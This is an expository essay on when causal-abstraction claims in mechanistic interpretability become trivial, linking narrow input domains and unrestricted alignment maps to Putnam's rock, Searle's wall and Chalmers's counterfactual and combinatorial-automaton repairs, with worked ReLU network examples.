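# When causal abstraction becomes trivial: narrow input domains and unrestricted alignment maps

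## What it means for a system to carry out an algorithm, in causal terms

Causal abstraction is a formal account of when a complicated system, such as a neural network or a brain, carries out a simpler algorithm. It describes both as sets of causes and effects. The algorithm counts as a correct description of the system if a change inside the system always has the effect that the algorithm predicts for the matching change. Researchers have used causal abstraction to study weather patterns, brains, batteries and epidemics. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2025) proposes it as the theoretical foundation of mechanistic interpretability, which tries to explain how neural networks behave by working out what their internal parts do.

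Researchers can read and change every number inside a neural network, but nobody has that kind of access to a brain or an economy. Yet a long list of these numbers explains very little to a human reader. So a researcher proposes an algorithm that people can understand, and then needs a way to tell whether the network works like that or merely gives the same answers.

Causal abstraction provides a test of whether a system carries out an algorithm, but the result depends on which inputs the researcher considers and how freely the researcher may translate the system's states into the algorithm's terms. With enough freedom, almost any system passes the test for almost any algorithm. The philosophers Hilary Putnam and John Searle raised a similar worry about computation in general around 1990.

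### Causal models and interventions

A causal model is a set of variables, each with a range of possible values. Whoever runs the model sets the input variables, and every other variable has a function that computes its value from the values of other variables. A neural network is already a causal model. Each unit is a variable, and its function is a weighted sum of the units that feed into it, usually followed by a simple non-linear step. An algorithm can also be written as a causal model, with one variable for each intermediate result.

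Intervening on a variable means setting it to a chosen value, regardless of what its normal causes would have produced. Formally, the intervention replaces that variable's function with a constant and leaves every other function unchanged, so all downstream variables are recomputed using the new value.

Geiger and colleagues illustrate the theory with a "same or different" task that psychologists have used to study abstract reasoning. The input is two pairs of objects. The right answer is yes if both pairs match or if neither does, and no if exactly one pair matches. An obvious algorithm compares the objects in the first pair, compares the objects in the second pair, and then compares the two verdicts. Let the four objects be single bits *a*, *b*, *c* and *d*, each 0 or 1. The algorithm then has three further variables:

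- B₁ is 1 if *a* = *b*, and 0 otherwise.
- B₂ is 1 if *c* = *d*, and 0 otherwise.
- C, the answer, is 1 (yes) if B₁ = B₂, and 0 (no) otherwise.

On the input 1, 1, 1, 0, the first pair matches and the second does not, so B₁ is 1, B₂ is 0 and the answer is no. If we intervene to set B₁ to 0, the answer changes to yes, even though *a* and *b* are still equal, because C depends on the first pair only through B₁.

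### A network built by hand for the task

Geiger and colleagues wrote out the weights of a small network that carries out this algorithm. Its units use the function ReLU, which leaves positive numbers as they are and turns negative ones into zero. With one bit per object, the network shrinks to two hidden layers of four units each and an output *o*:

h₁ = ReLU(*a* − *b*), h₂ = ReLU(*b* − *a*), h₃ = ReLU(*c* − *d*), h₄ = ReLU(*d* − *c*)

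k₁ = ReLU(h₁ + h₂ − h₃ − h₄), k₂ = ReLU(h₃ + h₄ − h₁ − h₂), k₃ = h₁ + h₂, k₄ = h₃ + h₄

*o* = ReLU(k₁ + k₂ − 0.99 k₃ − 0.99 k₄)

An output of zero means yes and anything above zero means no. The sum h₁ + h₂ is the absolute difference between *a* and *b*, so it is 0 when the first pair matches and 1 when it does not, and h₃ + h₄ does the same for the second pair. One input of each kind gives:

| Case | Input | h₁ to h₄ | k₁ to k₄ | *o* | Answer |
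| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Both pairs equal | 1, 1, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0 | yes |
| One pair equal | 1, 1, 1, 0 | 0, 0, 1, 0 | 0, 1, 0, 1 | 0.01 | no |
| Neither pair equal | 1, 0, 0, 1 | 1, 0, 0, 1 | 0, 0, 1, 1 | 0 | yes |

In the last row, the sum before the final ReLU is −1.98, so the ReLU outputs 0. If the two weights of −0.99 were +0.99 instead, the output would be +1.98, which would wrongly mean "no".

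With single bits, the network doesn't need those two weights, because k₁ + k₂ already separates the cases. It needs them when each object is a list of numbers, as in the original network, because two mismatched pairs can then differ by unequal amounts. Suppose the first pair differs by 0.5 in total and the second by 0.2. Then k₁ + k₂ is 0.3, which would count as a no, and subtracting 0.99 times 0.7 brings the sum below zero. If only the first pair differs, the sum is 0.5 − 0.495, which stays positive. A weight of exactly −1 would reduce that sum to zero and make every answer yes. The weight of −0.99 fails when both pairs differ but one difference is less than 1/199 of the other. *Intro to Distributed Alignment Search (DAS)*, Geiger's tutorial with working code, uses −0.999999 instead, and the resulting network gets all of 100,000 test examples right.

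### The consistency condition

So far, we know only that the network and the algorithm give the same answers. To claim that the network carries out the algorithm, we have to say where in the network the algorithm's variables are. For the hand-built network, the natural proposal is that h₁ and h₂ together correspond to B₁, h₃ and h₄ together to B₂, and *o* to C. The input bits correspond to themselves, and the units k₁ to k₄ don't correspond to anything in the algorithm.

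Each group also needs a rule that turns its state into a value of the algorithm's variable. For the first group, the state (0, 0) translates to B₁ = 1, while (1, 0) and (0, 1) both translate to B₁ = 0. Other states, such as (1, 1), have no translation because no input produces them. Geiger and colleagues prove that any such scheme breaks down into three simple operations: ignoring some variables (here the k units), merging others into one (h₁ with h₂), and merging values (the two ways the bits can differ become one value, "different").

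The scheme translates whole states of the network into whole states of the algorithm. Call that translation τ. It also translates interventions: setting the pair h₁, h₂ to (1, 0) becomes setting B₁ to 0. Call the translation of interventions ω. The network then carries out the algorithm, under this scheme, if

τ(run(S, *i*)) = run(A, ω(*i*))

for every intervention *i* that has a translation. S is the system, A is the algorithm, and "run" stands for the values that all the variables take once the intervention is in place. On the left, one intervenes on the system, lets it run and translates the result. On the right, one translates the intervention first and carries it out on the algorithm. Both routes have to end in the same place.

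If the input is again 1, 1, 1, 0 and we set h₁, h₂ to (1, 0), the network's second layer becomes 0, 0, 1, 1 and its output becomes 0, which translates to B₁ = 0, B₂ = 0 and C = 1. Setting B₁ to 0 directly in the algorithm, where B₂ is already 0, also gives C = 1.

When the condition holds and each algorithm variable has a separate group of system variables, the algorithm is a *constructive abstraction* of the system. Stricter and looser definitions exist, but most later work on neural networks starts from this one.

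### Interchange interventions

Most numbers an experimenter could put into h₁ and h₂ don't translate into values of the algorithm's variables, so experimenters usually take the numbers from another run of the same network. This is called an *interchange intervention*, and it needs two inputs, a base and a source. The experimenter runs the network on the source and records the state of one group of units, then runs it on the base while holding that group at the recorded state. Doing the same with the matching variable in the algorithm gives the output the network should produce if it carries out that algorithm.

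Let the base be 1, 1, 1, 0 and the source 1, 0, 0, 0. Only the first pair matches in the base, and only the second matches in the source, so the correct answer is no for both. On the source, h₁ and h₂ are (1, 0). Putting those values into the base run gives a first layer of 1, 0, 1, 0, a second layer of 0, 0, 1, 1 and an output of 0, which means yes. The algorithm also gives yes, because B₁ from the source and B₂ from the base are both 0. Neither input produces a yes by itself, so h₁ and h₂ cannot have carried over a finished answer from the source. They encoded whether the first pair matched, and the rest of the network used them that way.

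With interchange interventions, the researcher also doesn't need to write the translation rules by hand. If an input puts a group of units into a certain state, that state translates to whatever value the algorithm's variable has on the same input. This method can fail, as Geiger and colleagues point out, because two inputs may produce the same state in the system but different values in the algorithm, in which case the proposed match is wrong.

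The test can distinguish between algorithms that always give the same answer. Instead of comparing *a* with *b* and *c* with *d*, a rival algorithm compares *a* with *c* and *b* with *d*, and then compares the two verdicts. With single bits, it gives the same answer as the first algorithm on all sixteen inputs, since both determine whether the number of 1s is even. Inputs and outputs alone therefore can't tell the two apart. But h₁ and h₂ can't hold the rival's first verdict, whether *a* equals *c*, because the inputs 1, 0, 0, 0 and 1, 0, 1, 0 both put those units into the state (1, 0), and *a* equals *c* only in the second. No other hidden units can hold it either, because all of them are at zero for both 0, 0, 0, 0 and 0, 0, 1, 1, and *a* equals *c* only in the first.

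Real networks rarely match an algorithm perfectly, so researchers report *interchange-intervention accuracy* (IIA), the share of interchange interventions after which the system gives the output that the algorithm predicts. With sixteen inputs, there are 256 combinations of base and source for each of the two verdicts, and another 4,096 that replace both verdicts at once, each from its own source. The hand-built network matches the first algorithm on all of them, so its IIA is 100%. Geiger ran a similar check on the version with longer lists of numbers, and all 2,048 sampled interventions gave the predicted output. For the rival algorithm, with h₁ and h₂ in the role of its first verdict and h₃ and h₄ in the role of its second, the IIA is exactly 50%, which is chance level.

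IIA is less strict than the consistency condition because it compares only outputs, not the intermediate variables. It is also an average, so its value depends on which interventions the researcher samples and how often.

### What the definition leaves open

The hand-built network keeps each verdict in its own pair of units, but training seldom produces anything so neat. Geiger and colleagues give a small example, a network for the logical operation AND whose two middle units hold the two input bits in a coordinate system rotated by 20 degrees. The input (1, 0) puts the units at about 0.94 and −0.34, and the input (0, 1) puts them at about 0.34 and 0.94. Neither unit corresponds to either bit, so no grouping of units isolates either bit. Rotating the coordinates back by 20 degrees gives each bit its own axis.

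A function that re-describes the system's states in this way is an *alignment map*. It must be invertible (the original state can always be recovered from the new description) so that an experimenter can change one part of the description and translate the result back into a state of the network. Researchers usually search for a suitable map by computer, for instance with distributed alignment search (DAS), which trains a rotation to maximize the IIA. To say that a network carries out an algorithm then means that the algorithm is a constructive abstraction of the re-described network.

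Such a claim is *trivial* if it would be true of nearly every system. A trivial claim can be true, but it tells us almost nothing about the system in question. Whether a claim is trivial depends a good deal on two choices that the definition leaves to whoever makes the claim.

One is the input domain, the set of inputs over which the system and the algorithm are compared. Bases and sources both come from this set, so a smaller domain allows fewer interventions and makes the test easier to pass. Geiger and colleagues note that if the domain is a single input, which serves as both base and source, IIA only measures whether the system gives the right output. But restricting the domain to the eight inputs in which *b* equals *c* is enough to raise the rival algorithm's score on the hand-built network from 50% to 100%. On those inputs, comparing *a* with *b* is the same as comparing *a* with *c*,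 so no interchange among them can separate the two algorithms.

The other choice is which alignment maps to permit. Suppose a system copies the four bits into a middle layer and then looks up the answer in a table with sixteen entries, without ever comparing two bits. An alignment map can re-describe the middle layer by four quantities: whether *a* equals *b*, the bit *b*, whether *c* equals *d*, and the bit *d*. This map is invertible, because *b* and whether *a* equals *b* together fix *a*, and likewise for *c*. Under it, every interchange intervention on the two equality variables gives the result the first algorithm predicts, for an IIA of 100%. A different map, based on whether *a* equals *c* and whether *b* equals *d*, gives the rival algorithm 100% as well. In both cases the map computes the comparisons. A rotation that makes the difference between *a* and *b* one of its axes does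 not give the same result. Putting that difference from a source with *a* = 1 and *b* = 0 into a base where both are 1 leaves the layer at *a* = 1.5 and *b* = 0.5, for which the table has no entry.

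## Putnam and Searle: any object runs any program

Philosophers of mind met the same difficulty decades earlier, with a simpler definition of carrying out an algorithm. This definition, called the simple mapping account, goes back to Hilary Putnam's papers of the 1960s. Curtis-Trudel, in *Computation in Context*, states it roughly as follows. A function *f* maps each type of detailed physical state of a system to a state of the algorithm. The system carries out the algorithm if, whenever it is in a type that *f* maps to *m*₁ and the algorithm's rules lead from *m*₁ to *m*₂, it then goes into a type that *f* maps to *m*₂.

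A pocket calculator passes this test for addition. When someone presses 5 and then 7, it moves from states that stand for 5 and 7 to a state that stands for 12. The account also explains how machines made of different materials can run the same program, because it doesn't require any particular material.

The simple mapping account resembles the consistency condition of causal abstraction without the interventions. Read literally, it concerns only the states that the system happens to pass through, so nobody has to set anything to a different value and see what follows.

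This means a rock can add. In *How Computation Explains*, Richmond maps a rock's state in the first second to the number 5, its state in the next second to 7, and its state in the third to 12. The rock then goes from 5 and 7 to 12, just as the calculator did. If its next sum also begins with a 5, then 5 corresponds to "the state at second 1 or the state at second 4". Nearly all arguments of this kind depend on joining physical states with "or" in this way.

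Ian Hinckfuss gave an early example in a 1978 discussion at the Australasian Association of Philosophy. He described a pail of water standing in the sun, full of microscopic activity. In Shagrir's retelling in *Computation, implementation, cognition*, the pail has the functional organization of a human being if we group the water's states suitably. William Lycan, who discussed the example in print in 1981, made the weaker claim that the water might, by an enormous coincidence, be organized like a person for a while. The first reading is more worrying because it needs no coincidence, since whoever groups the states can produce the match whatever the water does.

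### Putnam's proof

Putnam turned this suspicion into a theorem in the appendix to his book *Representation and Reality* (1988). Giunti (2017) quotes it as "every ordinary open system is a realization of every abstract finite automaton". A finite automaton is a machine with a limited number of states and a rule that gives the next state. An open system is one that outside signals can reach, which includes rocks, chairs and practically everything else. Chalmers (1996) sets out the proof step by step in *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?*

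The main proof deals only with automata that have no inputs or outputs. The next state of such an automaton depends only on its current state, so its starting state determines every later state. Putnam's example has two states, A and B, each of which leads to the other. If it starts in A and runs for seven steps, it goes through the sequence ABABABA.

For the physical side, take a rock between 12:00 and 12:07. Putnam uses the term "maximal state" for the total physical condition of an object at one moment, in perfect detail. He then assumes two principles:

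- The Principle of Noncyclical Behavior: an ordinary object is in different maximal states at different times. Putnam's reason is that gravitational and electromagnetic signals from natural clocks reach every such object, so that even a rock that looks the same at 12:05 as at 12:01 differs in some detail.
- The Principle of Physical Continuity: roughly, physical fields vary without jumps. It plays a minor part, in the argument about causes.

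Putnam divides the seven minutes into one-minute intervals. He defines *s*₁ as the set of all maximal states the rock passes through from 12:00 up to, but not including, 12:01. The rock is "in *s*₁" whenever it is in any of them. He defines *s*₂ to *s*₇ in the same way for the other six minutes. No maximal state can belong to two of these sets, because the rock never returns to a maximal state it has left.

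Next comes the grouping:

*a* = *s*₁ or *s*₃ or *s*₅ or *s*₇

*b* = *s*₂ or *s*₄ or *s*₆

Let *a* correspond to A and *b* to B. During the seven minutes the rock goes through *a*, *b*, *a*, *b*, *a*, *b*, *a*, which translates to ABABABA. The same seven minutes will serve equally well for a different automaton, for instance one with three states that follow each other in the order X, Y, Z and then X again:

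| Interval | State of the rock | Two-state automaton | Three-state automaton |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 12:00–12:01 | *s*₁ | A | X |
| 12:01–12:02 | *s*₂ | B | Y |
| 12:02–12:03 | *s*₃ | A | Z |
| 12:03–12:04 | *s*₄ | B | X |
| 12:04–12:05 | *s*₅ | A | Y |
| 12:05–12:06 | *s*₆ | B | Z |
| 12:06–12:07 | *s*₇ | A | X |

Here X corresponds to "*s*₁ or *s*₄ or *s*₇", Y to "*s*₂ or *s*₅" and Z to "*s*₃ or *s*₆", although the rock's behavior is unchanged. For an automaton that needs a million steps, one can divide the seven minutes into a million intervals, since the rock is in a new maximal state at every instant.

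Putnam also wants the rock's being in *a* to cause it to go into *b*, since a mere succession of states would hardly count as a computation. He imagines a mathematically omniscient being who knows that the rock is in *a* at some moment and knows the conditions at its boundary. Using continuity, this being can work out the rock's exact maximal state. From the laws of nature and the later boundary conditions, it can then calculate that the rock will be in *b* during the next minute. This is the weakest step, because the later boundary conditions include whatever hits the rock during that minute, which is not part of its being in *a*.

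### One run, and a map made to fit it

The definition of causal abstraction leaves open the choice of inputs and the choice of map, and Putnam's proof exploits both. The automaton has no inputs, so the comparison covers a single run of the rock, from one starting condition and in one set of surroundings. The proof doesn't establish what the rock would have done if a cloud had covered the sun at 12:03. Yet the rule that A leads to B is supposed to hold whenever the automaton is in A. Chalmers begins his reply with this gap.

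The example makes the gap look smaller than it is, because ABABABA uses every state the automaton has. Suppose we add two states, C and D, that lead to each other but can't be reached from A. No part of the rock's seven minutes corresponds to C or D, so Putnam's construction assigns no physical states to them.

The map is built from the rock's actual run. Listing the maximal states that belong to *a* requires knowing, or perfectly forecasting, what the rock does in each of the seven minutes. These states need have nothing in common except that the rock was in them during an odd-numbered minute. Each group is a fixed set of maximal states, and time is used only to pick out its members. Chalmers therefore says that some critics misread Putnam when they complain that his states change with time.

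Suppose someone writes down both lists at 12:07 and tries to use them to predict the rock's next state. The automaton is in A, so the rock should now go into *b*. But by the Principle of Noncyclical Behavior, the maximal states that the rock enters from 12:07 on are on neither list. One can add the new states to *b* at 12:08, and update the lists in the same way after every later minute, but only once the rock has entered those states. The principle that keeps the two groups from overlapping therefore also prevents the map from covering the rock's future states.

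Widening the domain from one run to many is enough to block Putnam's proof as it stands, but not every argument of this type. In the example of the system with a sixteen-entry lookup table, loosening the restrictions on the map alone was enough to make the system fit two rival algorithms.

### Systems with inputs and outputs

Putnam did not claim that a rock realizes automata with inputs and outputs. We can group internal states however we like, but there are limits on what may count as an input or an output, and these limits depend on our purposes. If the inputs have to arrive through eyes or a keyboard, a rock cannot realize the automaton.

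For automata with inputs and outputs, Putnam offers the weaker result that any system with the right inputs and outputs realizes every automaton that has those same inputs and outputs. As before, he lists the system's successive states and assigns the first to the automaton's starting state. He assigns each later one to the state the automaton would have reached by then, given the inputs that have arrived. He then uses "or" to join all the physical states assigned to the same automaton state. The outputs match by assumption. The map again covers only the inputs that actually arrived.

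Chalmers gives an example of how much this would still prove. One machine outputs zero whatever number it receives. A second does a long calculation to test whether the number is prime, but outputs zero at every step and at the end, whatever it finds. If both receive 91, the second machine might try dividing it by 2, then by 3, and so on up to 7, which succeeds. The first machine does nothing of interest, but Putnam's method would still count it as having tested 91 for primality. Its maximal state keeps changing, so the method can assign one stretch of its idling to "trying 2", the next to "trying 3" and a later one to "7 divides it".

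If we write the two rival algorithms for the "same or different" task as automata, Putnam's weaker result likewise implies that any system that answers correctly is running both. This weaker result is the one that matters for neural networks, because people ask which algorithm a network runs only when it already does the task. A 2025 theorem has much the same form.

### The threat to functionalism

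Putnam was arguing against functionalism, a theory he had proposed himself. In *The nature of mental states* (Putnam, 1975), first published in 1967, he argued that pain is not a brain state, because animals with very different brains, such as mammals and mollusks, can presumably all be in pain. He proposed that pain is instead a functional state, defined by what causes it, what behavior it leads to and how it interacts with other mental states. In the computational form of functionalism, an automaton can describe this organization. The London Review of Books expected readers to take Putnam's 1988 book mostly as a denunciation of this earlier view.

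If having a mind means realizing the right automaton, and a rock realizes every automaton, then a rock has a mind. Shagrir points out that the theorem also applies to human brains, which are ordinary open systems. A brain therefore realizes every automaton at once, so its owner ought to have all possible minds.

A functionalist can reply that the automaton for a human mind has inputs and outputs, and that the rock has no sense organs or limbs. But the weaker result makes the inputs and outputs the only difference between a person and a rock, whereas functionalists had thought that the difference lay in the complexity of what goes on inside. Any two systems that behave alike would share every organization compatible with their behavior. Having a mind would then just mean having certain dispositions to behave, so functionalism, in Putnam's words, "would imply behaviorism". Functionalists had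 rejected behaviorism because two beings might behave in the same way and still have different mental lives if their internal workings differed, but Putnam's result leaves no such internal difference to appeal to.

The definition of "realize" determines how much of this a functionalist has to accept. Chalmers notes that Putnam gave no explicit definition, but Putnam's construction needs something close to the simple mapping account. A functionalist can therefore keep functionalism and take the theorem as a refutation of that account.

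The account also causes problems outside the philosophy of mind. Curtis-Trudel gives the example of a robot that finds its way through an obstacle course. We would like to predict its path from the algorithm it runs, but we can't if it runs every path-finding algorithm at once, including some that choose other paths. Whatever path it takes, we can find an algorithm that "explains" it afterwards. Or suppose a laptop needs time proportional to *n*² to sort a list of *n* items. We would naturally explain this by saying that it uses a slow method, selection sort, and that mergesort would have taken time proportional to *n* log *n*. That explanation fails if the laptop is also running mergesort.

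### Searle's wall

John Searle made a similar claim in his March 1990 presidential address to the Pacific Division of the American Philosophical Association, published as *Is the Brain a Digital Computer?* (Searle, 1990). In the most famous example in this literature, he held that the wall behind him was running WordStar, a popular word processor at the time, because some pattern in the movements of the wall's molecules has the same formal structure as the program. He added that a big enough wall would be running every program, including any that the brain runs.

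Searle gives no proof and does not describe the pattern. He also requires a sufficiently complex object, whereas Putnam requires only one that never repeats a maximal state. WordStar takes keystrokes as input, and a wall has no keys to receive them. Under Putnam's distinction, the wall could match a session of WordStar only if we treat the keystrokes as further internal states, which we are then free to match to states of the wall's molecules.

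But Searle thinks that a tighter definition of computation could probably rule out the wall, for example by requiring causal relations between the states of a program. Preston confirms that Searle considered his other argument more fundamental. It starts from how we define computers. Carburetors can be made of brass or steel, but they are defined by a physical effect, and nobody could build one out of pigeons. According to Searle, something is a computer because its states count as 0s and 1s or as other symbols, and they count as symbols only because someone treats them that way. He sums this up by saying that "syntax is not intrinsic to physics". Computation is therefore *observer-relative*, meaning that an object computes only in relation to someone who interprets it.

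This conclusion differs from Putnam's, and it would hold even if almost every mapping were illegitimate. Searle allows that we might discover a pattern of events in his brain with the same structure as vi, the text editor on his computer, but he denies that this would be discovering a computation. He argues that we might likewise find natural objects shaped like chairs, but they would not function as chairs until someone used or regarded them that way. In a reply to a letter in The New York Review of Books, he accepts that brains are digital computers in a trivial sense, since just about anything is. But he thinks the question whether they are intrinsically computers still lacks a clear meaning.

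Restrictions on inputs and maps can therefore answer Putnam's argument but not Searle's. Still, Searle's point may not make claims about computation empty. Curtis-Trudel borrows an example from the logician Gottlob Frege, who observed that a pile of playing cards has no number until we decide what to count. The number is fifty-two if we count cards and one if we count packs, but someone who has chosen to count cards can still get the number wrong. Similarly, somebody has to propose which units of a network stand for which variable of an algorithm, but interchange interventions can then show that the proposal is wrong, as they did for the rival algorithm in the hand-built network.

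## Philosophers' repairs: counterfactuals, separate parts and natural states

Putnam's map covered a single run of the rock, so the obvious repair is to require the map to hold for runs that never took place as well. If an automaton has a rule that takes A to B, a system implements it only if any state that counts as A would lead to one that counts as B, however the system got into the first state. Chalmers calls such a statement a "strong conditional" and requires one for every rule of the automaton, including rules that the actual run never uses. This widens the input domain but leaves the choice of map unrestricted.

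For some years philosophers thought the counterfactual requirement was enough to block the triviality arguments. Sprevak (2012), in *Three Challenges to Chalmers on Computational Implementation*, recalls that Chalmers at first thought so too. In 1996, however, Chalmers found a way around his own requirement.

### A clock and a dial

The rock's surroundings can disturb its sequence of states, and the rock has no states for the parts of the automaton that its run didn't reach. Chalmers removes both problems with two ordinary components. A *clock* goes through a fixed series of states whatever happens around it, and a *dial* has many positions and stays in whichever one it is set to. Sprevak remarks that a wristwatch inside the object would be enough.

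Take again the automaton in which A and B lead to each other, and so do C and D. We can label the states of an object with a clock and a dial like this:

| | Clock at 1 | Clock at 2 | Clock at 3 | Clock at 4 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Dial at 1 | A | B | A | B |
| Dial at 2 | C | D | C | D |

If the dial is at 1 and the clock moves from 2 to 3, the object goes from B to A, which follows the rule. If the dial had been at 2, the object would have gone from D to C, which also follows the rule. To fit a different automaton without inputs, we only have to change the letters in the cells and add dial positions until every state appears. The last tick of the clock is a minor problem because no state follows it, so Chalmers assumes a clock with infinitely many states. He thinks most continuous systems probably contain one.

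He doesn't find this result alarming, because automata without inputs have so little structure. Each starting state leads along a single path that ends in a loop. A wind-up toy or a videotape of somebody's life could follow such a path, and neither thinks. A mind must be able to respond differently depending on what happens to it, so he turns to automata with inputs.

### A system that only keeps records

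A clock can't implement an automaton that responds to inputs. Suppose the automaton tracks whether it has received an even or an odd number of 1s. From "even", a 0 should leave it in "even" and a 1 should move it to "odd". The clock goes to the same next state in both cases, and that state can't count as both "even" and "odd".

But a system that records its inputs goes into a different state for every possible sequence, so this conflict never arises. Suppose the recorder outputs 0 after every input, whatever it receives. Here are its first few states, labeled for two automata that also output 0 every time. One tracks whether the number of 1s is even, and the other tracks only the latest input, starting from 0:

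| Record | First automaton | Second automaton |
| --- | --- | --- |
| (empty) | even | latest was 0 |
| 0 | even | latest was 0 |
| 1 | odd | latest was 1 |
| 00 | even | latest was 0 |
| 01 | odd | latest was 1 |
| 10 | odd | latest was 0 |
| 11 | even | latest was 1 |

The record 1 is labelled "odd". If another 1 arrives, the record becomes 11, which is labelled "even", and if a 0 arrives, it becomes 10, which is still labelled "odd". The strong conditionals hold in both columns for every input that might arrive, however far we extend the table. But the counting is done by whoever fills in the column, not by the recorder.

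Chalmers proves that a system with an input record and a dial implements every automaton that has the same input-output behavior. The dial handles states that the automaton can't reach from its starting state. So the machine that outputs zero whatever it receives does test numbers for primality after all, once we give it a record and a dial. Chalmers finds this counterintuitive but says that "we are stuck with it". Two people who behave alike would also implement all the same automata if each carried a video camera and a dial. Even a system that looks up its outputs in a giant table covering every series of inputs might implement the same automata. A free choice of map can therefore make the claim trivial even when the domain includes every possible input.

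Some philosophers object to the counterfactual requirement for a different reason. Tim Maudlin argued in 1989 that meeting the requirement can't matter to conscious experience. Suppose part of a machine is idle while the machine has some experience, and someone blocks a connection there that would have been used only if things had gone differently. Maudlin found it hard to believe that the experience would change. *Counterfactuals cannot count*, Bishop's rejoinder to Chalmers, also attacks the requirement. This objection has some force against theories of consciousness, but much less against claims about algorithms, because the claim that a network compares *a* with *b* already implies something about what the network would do if *a* or *b* were different.

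### Automata with parts

Chalmers blames the failure on the automata, whose states are single labels with no internal structure, while the state of a brain or a computer has many parts that affect one another. He therefore introduces the *combinatorial state automaton*, whose state is a list of components, each with a small number of possible values. A separate rule for each component computes its next value from the old components and the inputs. A physical system implements such an automaton only if each component corresponds to its own region of the system and every combination of component values leads to the right successor.

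Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, point out that these automata fit easily into the framework of causal models, with the components as variables. The separate regions then correspond to the separate groups of system variables in constructive abstraction. The repair restricts the map, which has to work region by region. It also widens the domain, because the rules have to hold for combinations of component states that may never occur in an ordinary run.

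A small example shows what this blocks. An automaton has two components, P and Q, each 0 or 1. At every step, P becomes 1 if P and Q were equal and 0 otherwise, while Q keeps its value. Suppose we try to map this automaton onto a system with two regions that each keep their own record and ignore each other, using the first region for P and the second for Q. If the first region is in a state that counts as P = 1, its next state should count as P = 1 when the second region's state counts as Q = 1, and as P = 0 when it counts as Q = 0. But the first region goes into the same next state either way, so no labeling can be right. An interchange intervention would reveal the mismatch in the same way.

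A false implementation can get around this only if each region records the previous state of every region. Chalmers concedes that such a system would satisfy his definition, and he calculates how fast it would grow. With three regions, each record triples in length at every step, so after 100 steps it is about 5 × 10⁴⁷ times as long as at the start. A system that imitated a brain this way would reach the edge of the universe within a fraction of a second of brain activity. No such system will ever be found, but Chalmers still thinks it shouldn't count as an implementation. He suggests requiring a uniform mechanism behind each transition, or requiring each state to be causally relevant to what follows, but leaves the details of both for later.

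The growth argument does not rule out false implementations of very short computations. In the system with the sixteen-entry lookup table, suppose one region of the middle layer holds *a* and *b* and the other holds *c* and *d*. If we group the states of each region by whether its two bits are equal, every combination of region states gives the output that the first algorithm for the "same or different" task predicts. If we instead put *a* with *c* and *b* with *d*, the system fits the rival algorithm equally well. The regions are separate in both cases. Chalmers's condition prevents the map from mixing regions but lets it group the states within a region in any way.

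### What Chalmers needs the result for

Chalmers defends the idea that the right computation is enough for a mind. According to *A Computational Foundation for the Study of Cognition*, computation can specify patterns of causal organization, and having a mind depends on such patterns. Two systems with the same organization would then have the same mental life, including conscious experience, even if one were made of neurons and the other of silicon.

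This thesis is only as plausible as the account of what it takes to have the organization. If every system with the right behavior has it, then an infinite lookup table is as conscious as a person, which Chalmers calls troubling. According to a theorem of automata theory, any two automata without parts that have the same input-output behavior also implement a single simpler automaton with that behavior. If the extra structure of the larger automata is only a detail of implementation, a mind again depends only on behavior.

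With combinatorial automata, Chalmers can say that only a small fraction of physical systems have a given complex organization. He can also describe people who are blind, deaf and paralyzed, since an automaton with parts has structure even without inputs and outputs. He accepts that most systems carry out more than one automaton, and that every system carries out the trivial one with a single state. Against Searle, he argues that an observer can choose which of these descriptions to use but can't make a false one true.

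### Are separate regions the right condition?

Without some independence condition, combinatorial automata would be no better than ordinary ones. We could let "P = 1" stand for any collection of states of the whole system, and the recorder would again count as an implementation. Sprevak makes the same point with arithmetic. A state with components 1 and 2 can be written as the single number 2¹ × 3² = 18, from which we can recover both components. Combinatorial automata are therefore just ordinary automata in a different notation, unless writing the components separately places some requirement on the physical system.

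Sprevak argues that separate regions are neither necessary nor sufficient. They aren't necessary because real devices do without them. AM radio signals can share space and differ only in frequency. Mercury delay lines, an early form of computer memory, kept pulses apart by their timing, and modern computers physically move data around without disturbing the computation. Chalmers accepts this part of the criticism in a later paper, quoted in Schiller's *The Swapping Constraint*, where he admits that his condition also excludes some reasonable implementations.

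To show that separate regions aren't sufficient, Sprevak divides an object into several regions that share borders. Each region is an ordinary open system, so Putnam's theorem applies to it, and we can count whatever happens at the borders as the signals the regions exchange. This argument is less convincing. It follows the regions through only one run, and Sprevak writes that extending it to other possible runs "is not hard". But each region would then have to react differently to every combination of the others' states, and the same requirement makes the records in Chalmers's false implementations grow so fast.

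Sprevak still thinks that independence is the right idea, but he objects that nobody has defined independence between two physical features in a way that excludes rocks but includes radios.

### Natural and unnatural groupings

Many people first object to Putnam that "*s*₁ or *s*₃ or *s*₅ or *s*₇" isn't a real physical state. Chalmers did not rely on this objection because he doubts that any objective line between natural and unnatural states could exclude such combinations, and he needs an objective line if having a mind is to be an objective matter. Sprevak adds that grouping states with "or" is not wrong in itself. Countless arrangements of particles have the same total electric charge. One state of a personal computer may likewise include signals in quite different places, so a ban on all such groupings would mean that personal computers don't compute.

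Several philosophers have therefore looked for rules about which groupings to allow. Jack Copeland, in *What Is Computation?* (1996), treated Putnam's map as a non-standard interpretation, like the ones logicians construct to make a set of axioms true of objects it wasn't meant to describe. He required that the labels not be drawn up after the event and that the labeled system support the right counterfactuals. These conditions restrict both the map and the domain. They exclude the rock but not the recorder, because we can fill in the recorder's column before the first input arrives.

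In *When Physical Systems Realize Functions* (1999), Matthias Scheutz proposed using a physical theory to determine a system's states before asking what the system computes. This restricts only the map. But as Curtis-Trudel points out, a theory seldom singles out one set of states. Electromagnetic theory lets us divide the voltages in a circuit into those near 0 and those near 5 volts, but it equally lets us divide them into those up to 6 volts and those from 6 to 8.

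Peter Godfrey-Smith showed in 2009 how much depends on the groupings even when the inputs and outputs are beyond dispute. His example is a machine that sells Coke for 15 cents:

| Money held | 5-cent coin | 10-cent coin |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing | holds 5 cents, no output | holds 10 cents, no output |
| 5 cents | holds 10 cents, no output | holds nothing, gives a Coke |
| 10 cents | holds nothing, gives a Coke | holds nothing, gives a Coke and 5 cents |

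In the argument as Schiller retells it, a bucket of water replaces the inside of the machine, and the coins fall into it. Each coin puts the water into a state it has never been in before and causes ripples unlike any others. A designer who knew enough about the water could work out in advance which ripples follow each sequence of coins, then build a device that gives a Coke for the ripples on one list, a Coke and change for those on another, and nothing for the rest. From outside, the bucket would behave like a Coke machine until the lists ran out.

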